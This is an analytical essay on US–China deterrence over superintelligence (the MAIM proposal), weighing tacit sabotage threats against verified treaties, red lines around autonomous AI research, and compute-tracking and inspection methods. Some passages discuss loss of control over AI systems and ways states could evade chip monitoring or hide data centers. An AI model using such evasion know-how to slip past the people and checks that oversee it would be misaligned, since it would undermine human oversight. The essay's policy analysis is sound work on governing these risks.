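# Should US–China AI Deterrence Be Written into Verified Agreements or Left Tacit?

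## How AI deterrence between the United States and China is supposed to work

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and some of the most powerful companies in the field are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of such a system could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone, so other states have reason to interfere while it is still being built. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that the threat of such interference already deters the great powers from bidding for AI dominance, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters them from nuclear war. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

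Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. Their proposal leaves open whether the restraint they describe would stay unwritten and rest on what each government believes the other would do, or whether Washington and Beijing would turn it into agreements that each side can check. AI was among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, as Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

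### Deterrence and its nuclear model

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines deterrence as shaping how others perceive risk in order to influence their behavior. The risk is that a particular act, called the red line, will trigger a harmful response. Deterrence can be tacit, resting on each side's understanding of what the other would do rather than on a written agreement. Hendrycks gave the example of power grids in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025): China could bring down an American grid without great difficulty, but holds off because the United States would probably do the same back.

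Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the best-known case. Two nuclear states reach it when each could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike, so that neither gains by shooting first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the logic into a line of algebra. Let π be the chance that a first strike wipes out the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can reply, V the prize if it does, D the destruction that the attacker suffers if it does not, and I the cost of the attempt. Striking breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the prize has to be worth at least

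V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of success needs a prize of about 12, while one with a 1 percent chance needs a prize of 10,000. As the chance falls towards zero, the required prize grows without limit.

A race to advanced AI has no second strike of this kind. If the winning state's system obeys it, that state dominates the loser in every field, and the loser has nothing left to retaliate with. MAIM therefore depends on acting early. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, a state under MAD threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state under MAIM threatens to sabotage a project before it succeeds. In the formula, the threat mainly affects π, because a government that expects its rivals to sabotage its project has little reason to risk much on it.

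Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program as a precedent, but it is a discouraging one. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's facilities and force Tehran to bargain the program away had not succeeded by November 2026. China, unlike Iran, also has nuclear weapons it could use to retaliate.

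### The argument step by step

Hendrycks and colleagues begin with what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. They think it could speed up all later military invention, and they distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that could cripple a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer be deterred by nuclear weapons. AI might reveal where its rivals' submarines and mobile launchers are hidden, or produce a missile defense good enough to stop any retaliation. Other countries would then depend on that state's goodwill, and its assurances would count for little. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

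States have considered preventive attacks for similar reasons before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. These episodes are good evidence that fear of a rival's breakthrough leads states to consider such attacks, but little evidence that they carry them out, since Washington attacked neither country and both built their arsenals.

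A government could doubt the monopoly argument and still want to stop the project. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that whoever builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose it, and that rivals are in danger either way. The risk of losing control gives more states a motive to interfere. An ally of the United States might not fear American dominance, but it would share the consequences of an American accident.

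Both dangers are greatest during an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja define as AI research and development that is fully autonomous, rather than AI-assisted as it is today. AI systems would design their successors with little human oversight. Hendrycks said in the interview that a leading company at the time had perhaps 200 researchers, and that once an AI could do their job well, the company could run 100,000 copies of it, each working at a hundred times human speed. Rivals might then be unable to close a lead of a few months. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore name recursion as an activity that would warrant sabotage. This makes it the scheme's red line, though critics dispute whether it is a usable one.

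For the threat to work, rivals must be able to find the project. Hendrycks thinks a secret one is no longer possible, because satellites would pick up the construction and people would notice several hundred top researchers going missing. The facilities are conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment as of November 2026, and the next, Colossus 2, at about 946. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch, a private research group, compiles its database *AI data centers* from satellite imagery and permits, and in November 2026 it also published a report on Huawei's Horinger site in China. If a private group can find this much, intelligence services can find more. But satellites record only a building and its power supply,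 not whether it is running a recursion or answering customers' questions, and much of the case for inspections comes from that gap.

Rivals must also be able to damage each other's AI projects, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that for now they can. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in halls so large and hot that a state could not easily put them underground, the developers' security is lax, and the supply chains for AI chips are fragile. Attacks in the Persian Gulf have since shown that data centers are physically vulnerable. Fortune (2026) reported that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the attack put two of the region's three service zones offline, and the Uptime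 Institute called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. But Iran was already at war and the sites were commercial ones in third countries, so the strikes don't show whether Washington or Beijing would be willing to hit a data center on the other's soil in peacetime.

If these premises hold, each government expects its rival to detect and disable any bid for dominance, so neither makes one. The threat alone may be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that such deterrence slows both sides, whereas a race would speed both up. Hendrycks expects the powers to keep competing in robotics, drones and chip manufacturing. In the larger strategy that he, Schmidt and Wang set out, the United States also builds up its own industry and keeps AI chips away from terrorists. Those chips supply most of the compute, the computing power used to train and run AI.

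Whether this deterrence already exists is less clear than the abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests. The abstract says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture", but a page later the paper refers to a dynamic that states are "already approaching". *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece published in Time the week the paper was released, says MAIM will become the default once nations recognize the possibility. Hendrycks told an interviewer in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might be later, and was not claiming that China was thinking in these terms. The cautious versions are more plausible, because an unwritten threat restrains only a government that knows about it, and in early 2025 Hendrycks and his coauthors had no evidence that Beijing did.

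### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM "potentially stable" and say that maintaining it could require care, mostly to keep a limited act of sabotage from growing into a war. They borrow the idea of an escalation ladder, a ranked series of responses that each side understands in advance. The ladder rises from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities. Any step meant to disable or delay a rival's project is a maiming attack. A state that climbs one rung at a time can show growing alarm and leave its rival room to stop. Hendrycks considers the physical rungs largely unnecessary if the lower ones are credible.

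*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes placing large data centers far from cities. Nuclear planners learned to target military bases rather than populations, and remote siting would similarly help protect civilians if a data center were attacked. A government could do this alone and benefit whatever its rival did.

The advice against fortifying data centers is harder for a state to follow alone. Deterrence requires that each state be able to damage the other's data centers, so the advice is to leave them vulnerable. The precedent cited is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses in order to stay exposed to each other. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only missile strikes would be left as a threat, and the standoff would become "dangerously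 unstable". But a state gains nothing by leaving its own facilities vulnerable unless the other does the same, which is the usual reason for putting such a promise in writing.

Security poses a related problem, since the proposal also calls for AI developers to protect their models from terrorists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues that security must fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep out non-state groups but weak enough for governments to see and sabotage each other's work. The paper rates the arrangement's stability as ambiguous and its risk of war as high, and warns that it holds only while projects stay visible and vulnerable.

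The last measure is transparency. A government that relies on spies alone may mistake an ordinary commercial data center for a dangerous one and attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, including some that AI systems would carry out to protect trade secrets. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members make unarmed flights over one another's territory to check for hidden missile deployments.

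The United States withdrew from both treaties, from the first in 2002 and the second in 2020, which casts doubt on the case for written agreements. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Mutual nuclear deterrence has continued without these treaties, which defenders of tacit arrangements may cite in their favor. Perry World House is more pessimistic, concluding that nuclear risks have grown considerably while the means of managing them have weakened.

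### Tacit and formal instruments

The paper contains both sides of the argument about agreements. In its account, MAIM can steady relations without "lengthy treaty negotiations", because states need only recognize the situation they are in. But it also recommends inspections, jointly controlled off-switches, and understandings against fortification. Its four instruments differ in what they do and in whether a state can use them without its rival's consent.

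| | Finding out what a rival is doing | Stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Done alone (tacit) | Espionage | Sabotage |
| Done together (formal) | Verification, such as inspections | Joint off-switches |

Deterrence is tacit when states rely on the upper row alone, and becomes more formal as they add measures from the lower row. A verified agreement is a written commitment with agreed ways for each side to check compliance. A joint off-switch adds an agreed way to shut a project down. (Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" more broadly, for all the technical, legal and institutional machinery that a worldwide halt would need.) Confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or a promise to give notice of accidents, are cooperative steps that fall short of the lower row. They can keep one government from misreading the other, but they do not limit anyone's capabilities.

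Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that agreements would work by themselves. They reject proposals for a voluntary halt, in which the major powers would pause once their models showed hazardous abilities, because militaries want those abilities. They call a treaty without verification "toothless", since each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on with its own. Even with verification, they expect states to break the treaty, and some to attempt an intelligence recursion, unless there is a threat of force behind it. Under their scheme, states would use sabotage to enforce an agreement and inspections to avoid resorting to sabotage by mistake.

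Six months after the paper, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, explained how the two rows relate. They wrote that "more minimal forms of MAIM do not require new treaties", while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They expect deterrence to begin with what each nation can do alone and to mature into international verification. In their view, governments will not rush into inspections without a strong cause, and the prospect of sabotage supplies one. Barnett and Scher, who would prefer a verified halt, list what might bring about this transition as an open research question. They suggest credible promises of non-aggression or a sharing of benefits as possibilities.

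### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will forestall destabilizing projects "for some years", until states can move to something they can verify. The conclusion of *Superintelligence Strategy* sketches a possible future in which ordinary uses of AI make countries richer, governments see more to gain from trade with one another, and tensions ease. The powers could then allow a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and negotiated terms for sharing the benefits. Hendrycks told his interviewer that this would come "much later on". The strategy is therefore meant to keep any one state from pursuing superintelligence alone, not to rule it out forever. Governments could not reach the outcome it hopes for by tacit understanding, because they would have to agree on who supervises the work, how fast it may go and who gets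 what.

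## Whether deterrence can hold without an agreement

Until governments reach such an agreement, the standoff would have to rest on what each side expects the other to do. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published a month after the proposal, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examines whether that would be enough. He lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. Two concern the threat, which the rivals must be able and willing to carry out. The last two concern the threatened state. The threatened cost must exceed what that state stands to gain, and its leaders must respond to costs and benefits. Abecassis finds weaknesses in all three groups and considers those in the red line the most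 serious.

### Red lines

The red line in MAIM is intelligence recursion. This is a problem because AI research becomes automated by degrees. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Anthropic, the American company that develops the model Claude, proposes that developers report how much of their AI research AI itself performs. Anthropic said that Claude led about 26 percent of its own AI research work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives that figure for August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work and fully autonomous in none of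 it.

Recursion means fully autonomous research, so Anthropic had not crossed the line. But a Chinese official reading these figures would have had to decide whether a rise of at least 26-fold in six months had already brought the company too close to it. No percentage, whether 50 or 80, is an obvious point at which to act. Abecassis calls this problem "salami slicing," in which a state advances in steps too small for any one of them to justify a response.

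A foreign government would also struggle to obtain such a figure on its own. IT之家 reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages, used Claude to study how staff carried them out, and used a separate Claude model to grade the degree of automation. Satellites cannot supply those records, and Beijing has little reason to trust a grade from an American company's own model.

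Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make recursion possible, is also difficult. MIRI points out that a model trained to program well will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developer wanted that. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a foreign rival knows even less about them. Developers can also extend those abilities afterwards with further training and new software tools.

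Monitoring a rival's AI progress can err in two directions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, describes a false alarm in which Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what is really a national cloud-computing program. In the opposite case, American spies miss a new model design and China reaches superintelligence first. As evidence that such a miss is possible, Arnold cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Its developers needed far less hardware than their American competitors, partly because of better algorithms, so counting chips and data centers would have given a poor idea of their progress.

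Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line does not need to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. Delaney similarly observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that NATO has never specified what a Russian jet must do before an ally shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would fire. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI", or human-level AI, would be useless. They expect governments to clarify the line through regular talks and, if talks fail, through early acts of sabotage that show where it lies.

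These examples show that a state can leave its response vague. They are less useful for AI, because a blackout or a jet in foreign airspace is easy to see, whereas a government may not know whether its rival has begun a recursion. This uncertainty lets the rival continue and tempts the government to act on suspicion.

Time to respond would make up for some of this. Arnold and Abecassis worry that a recursion could finish before anyone abroad noticed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months to years, which would leave "plenty of time to disrupt". They add that if recursion proves too late a trigger, inspections and other transparency measures could support earlier triggers. This fallback is reasonable, though using it would mean the arrangement was no longer tacit.

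### Credible threats

A threat can deter by denial, persuading a state that its attempt will fail, or by punishment, persuading it that retaliation would outweigh the gains. MAIM relies mainly on denial, since the lower rungs of its escalation ladder target the AI project itself. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. If an attacker corrupts a training run, the developer can go back to the last good copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. AI hardware that several companies run at different sites would be harder to reach, and operators could cut the power before the damage spread. In the war games Abecassis draws on, the American and Chinese sides regularly sabotage each other and both projects continue more slowly, though he concedes that the games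 are a limited sample.

Physical attack is no more certain to work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, cites a commentary for the research organization RAND in which he, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller judged that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney is less dismissive of sabotage, because computing power is still concentrated and protecting it would take so much time, effort and money that a rival might catch up. China could also hide malicious code in an American model, or claim to have done so. The Pentagon might then hesitate to use the model for anything important, which would deny the United States much of the military benefit even if its chips were undamaged.

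A state that is able to sabotage a rival's AI projects may still be unwilling to, because it fears retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy to show that vague threats work. If the policy does work, it also protects American data centers from Chinese sabotage, at least when the damage would be severe. The danger grows as attacks escalate. Delaney observes that China seems to have no way to launch its long-range missiles at the United States while making clear to Washington that they are not nuclear.

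Hendrycks and Khoja say that objections about retaliation and attribution judge MAIM by the wrong standard, because a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back, whoever the saboteur may be. This is a fair defense of deterrence by denial, but it is hard to reconcile with their hope that early sabotage will show a rival what won't be tolerated. Engineers who blame a ruined training run on faulty equipment won't recognize it as a warning from Beijing.

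Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of a maiming attack on a rival's AI projects to give states the leverage to demand transparency. Abecassis calls this circular because a state must say which projects it would attack, but cannot know which ones are dangerous without the inspections the threat is meant to secure. The state could instead threaten things it can already identify, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, until its rival allowed inspections. Abecassis considers this unprecedented and close to blackmail.

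Hendrycks and Khoja think the process could begin with ordinary espionage and grow from there, since both governments would prefer some mutual visibility to an unrestrained race. Even imperfect espionage could start talks, so the problem is not strictly circular. But the poorer the intelligence, the broader the threat has to be, and a broad threat against commercial data centers risks the misdirected attack that inspections are supposed to prevent.

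### Costs and gains

Even a believable threat may be too small to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state which stops its own AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, since either way it has no program. Suppose a state values success at 1,000 and must spend 20 on the attempt. If the program has a 5 percent chance of surviving sabotage, the attempt is still worth 50 − 20 = 30, while giving up is worth nothing. To deter that state, its rivals must push the chance of success below 2 percent or threaten a further penalty of more than 30.

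Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without a calculation. Delay alone will not stop a government that thinks world dominance or its own survival is at stake, so the deterring state would have to threaten punishment beyond the AI project. Deterrence by punishment is generally less stable and more likely to escalate. The calculation, however, leaves out the chance that the winner loses control of its system, and a government that took this risk seriously would value winning less.

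Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to stop the race. A state that fortifies its data centers against sabotage has less to spend on research. Threats tied to the riskiest methods, especially recursion, may steer it towards safer ones. If it refuses talks and keeps fortifying, its rivals at least learn what it intends. This is a good argument that MAIM can slow the race, but a weaker one that it can keep a standoff stable, because the last benefit comes when the standoff is already breaking down.

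Abecassis gives MAIM most credit on the seventh condition, that leaders respond to costs. Leaders often dislike large risks and might abandon a huge investment that sabotage could wipe out. But they must first believe in the danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely for now. The same disbelief would weaken MAIM, since a government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously won't threaten anyone over it. Mazarr notes that, by most reports, Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual and don't expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage.

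### The pressure to strike first

If both governments did come to believe in the danger, they might become too ready to act. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's progress with near-paranoid attention and cannot tell when the critical moment has come. Arnold describes a possible spiral in which each side could reason that if it looks close to superintelligence, its rival will attack, so it should attack first.

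Mazarr thinks the problem comes from misreading the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace by making a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of a first strike to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this contrast but deny that it counts against MAIM, because fear of losing the race would push states towards preemption with or without their proposal. They argue that an escalation ladder and agreed warnings give states a safer way to act on that fear.

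They are right that the pressure comes from the race. Neither side gives much weight to another point in their favor. An attack on a data center leaves the victim's hackers and missiles intact, so until one state has superintelligence, the other can answer sabotage with sabotage. The prospect of this form of retaliation should discourage casual attacks, but that deterrent disappears as soon as a state believes its rival is about to win, which is when the temptation to strike is greatest.

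Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, reverses two parts of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and the United States would hide, disperse, duplicate and defend its own AI systems, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to leave their projects vulnerable. Mazarr wants enough protection that no one could expect to disable the American AI sector in a single attack, which would restore something like the assured retaliation of the Cold War. The strategy also includes better intelligence on Chinese AI, enough continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and preparation across society for AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War to argue for a more resilient AI sector.

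The two schools disagree mainly about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with laboratory tests and factories slowing its effects. No single advance would then be worth a war, and resilience would be enough. If recursive self-improvement instead turned a lead of months into one that couldn't be closed, hardened data centers would protect the state that was pulling ahead. Anthropic's figures show continuous change, as Mazarr would expect, but at a speed that leaves little time to adjust, so they don't settle the disagreement.

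Unlike most written commitments, the promise not to attack needs little inspection. A missile strike would be obvious, although covert sabotage might not be. Mazarr sees the promise as a base for further confidence-building measures and does not claim that it would be enough on its own, given how little the two governments trust each other.

### How likely is it to work?

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has put numbers on the argument. Delaney takes the case in which the United States leads and China does the threatening, and divides it into three claims:

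- China expects near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (60 percent).
- If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about a 25 percent chance, in Delaney's account, that MAIM's dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly by much longer. This estimate does not cover whether the standoff remains peaceful or lasts until superintelligence is safe to build. Delaney treats the durability of any MAIM regime as a separate question that depends crucially on verification.

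The 25 percent figure is hard to interpret even as an estimate of delay, because it is the chance that China causes a six-month delay and the United States then gives way. The second claim already includes the delay, so the first two alone imply a 42 percent chance of one. The figure also leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which Washington holds back because it expects sabotage and China never has to act. The estimate is most useful for showing that Delaney considers the whole chain less likely than not, even though each step is more likely than not.

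### What the nuclear record suggests

Washington and Moscow tried both written and unwritten restraint during the Cold War. Early in 1963 they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying the ban required on-site inspections, but inspectors might also spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The talks failed, and the treaty the two powers signed that summer left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Both went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

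Governments may therefore write down only the restraints they can check from a distance. For AI, that would favor limits on large data centers over limits on recursion, which takes place inside them. Recursion may be even harder to detect than an underground nuclear test, which shakes the ground, because from outside it may look like any other heavy use of computers.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is the closest precedent for MAIM's advice against hardening. The United States and the Soviet Union put their limits on missile defense in writing because neither trusted the other to keep to them otherwise. Each relied on its own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's. American satellites caught at least one serious violation, a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk, in 1983, and Moscow admitted it six years later. The treaty lasted three decades,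 until Washington withdrew to build missile defenses. Improvements in computer security would be harder to detect than a large radar that takes years to build in plain view, and AI companies need them against ordinary thieves anyway.

The nuclear cuts of 1991 are the best argument for doing without a treaty. On September 27 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries removed thousands of weapons from deployment without inspections, far faster than they could have negotiated a treaty. But the pledges were public rather than tacit, and both leaders wanted the weapons gone. Washington feared that a disintegrating Soviet Union would lose track of its warheads. American officials later accused Russia of failing to keep some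 of its promises, and without inspections the two governments had no agreed way to settle the dispute. A government would find it much harder to give up an AI company's best model on the strength of a rival's announcement, because it would still want the model.

Little of the nuclear arms control treaty system remains today. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, well before the treaty lapsed. The treaties made mutual vulnerability cheaper and more predictable but did not create it, so deterrence has outlived them. Daley doubts that AI offers the same foundation. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides' acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability. In an AI race that one side might win permanently, the leader has a reason to refuse any monitoring that would warn its rival in time to respond.

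## How an agreement could be verified

MIRI has proposed the kind of monitoring that the leader in an AI race would have to accept. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt on superintelligence, possibly for decades. It is the most detailed proposal of its kind, though they acknowledge that neither government yet has the political will to adopt it.

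### MIRI's draft agreement

The central limit is on training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models. The ban starts just below the scale of some well-known 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the 2026 conference version of their paper.

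A second limit, on hardware, would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so an unmonitored cluster could hardly break the ban. But they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so the rule does little to enforce the lower threshold.

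Better algorithms would let developers do more with the compute they were still allowed, so the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. It makes exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, check their use and oversee the research controls. Its director could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council, which would act by consensus, would also approve "challenge inspections" of suspected sites. On its face, the consensus rule would let either government block an inspection of its own territory, though each could still rely on its own satellites and spies.

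Members would first respond to a violation with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, they may disrupt the offending project by other means, which the draft calls Protective Actions. An accuser would not have to prove intent, because the draft treats any unauthorized development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The last resort is close to a maiming attack, except that the parties would have agreed beforehand on what justifies one.

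The conference version admits that under the agreement, the parties would forgo useful AI and risk leaking secrets, some paths to authoritarian abuse would open, and the United States would give up its lead. Washington is likely to find losing that lead the hardest to accept.

### Counting and locating the chips

Verifying such an agreement requires knowing where the chips are, what they are computing, and whether any are hidden. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the measures in eight proposals by which of these questions they address, and ask at what facility size each measure would stop working.

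New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them or the parts and machines they require. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to its data center. China's own chip factories would also have to admit inspectors, and under MIRI's draft any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside Beijing, so the draft cites as a precedent the arrangement under which international nuclear inspectors already visit the island's reactors.

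Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch could trace to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of the size MIRI wants monitored. Knowing who owns the chips also does not show where they are. Epoch's catalogue of data centers, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 percent of the chips.

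The simplest way to keep track of declared chips is to have inspectors visit each data center, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access. But inspectors can count only the chips the host shows them.

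The chip-based alternative is a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into or attached to a chip that reports or limits the chip's location or activity. To prove its location, a chip would answer signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and each server. This requires no visit and need not reveal the chip's exact location. But the chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

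### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the host has to show that any computing time missing from its records is too little for a forbidden training run. In a data center with 10,000 H100s working at half their maximum speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 560,000 of the nearly 88 million chip-hours available in a year. The host would have to account for more than 99 percent of its computing time to rule out such a run.

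*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, any one of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own if fully built. The first uses security features inside the chip, which would record traces of its work for confidential analysis. This gives the closest view of what a chip is doing, and some versions of these features are already common. The main weakness is that China has little reason to trust a log kept by an American chip. Older chips might also need replacing.

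Two further layers use attached devices, some of which could be fitted to existing chips. A network tap would read the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the host had declared. Sensors would measure quantities such as power use, from which inspectors could estimate how much computing had been done. Inspectors would also re-run samples of the declared work on a small cluster secured by both governments and check whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version, a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip, could be designed and tested in under two years. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and list the taps, the sensors and the analysis among the unsolved problems. They expect that a determined state could get around both the built-in and the attached layers until engineers make substantial progress.

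A cruder method could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could run models for users but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The method depends on training a model being clearly different from using one. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, has blurred that difference, because much of the work is generating answers, as in ordinary use.

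Until verification technology matures, an agreement would have to rely on inspectors with permanent physical access to facilities, as MIRI's draft does at first. If the inspectors still could not tell what a facility was doing, they could have its power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable even in the worst case, though the host would lose all the facility's income.

### Finding undeclared sites

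Hidden facilities are the weakest point of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a data center that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. The evidence for this threshold is thin because it comes mainly from one image classifier, which found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but also say that nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state were actively concealing it.

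Electricity records provide some additional evidence of a data center, which draws a large, steady load day and night. But aluminum smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw similar loads, and the records usually belong to utilities in the country under suspicion.

On these figures, satellites could help enforce a high limit on training but could do little to enforce one as strict as MIRI's. At half speed, a site with 10,000 H100s would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same site would take more than six years to reach. Enforcing MIRI's limit would therefore depend on tracking chips and on people.

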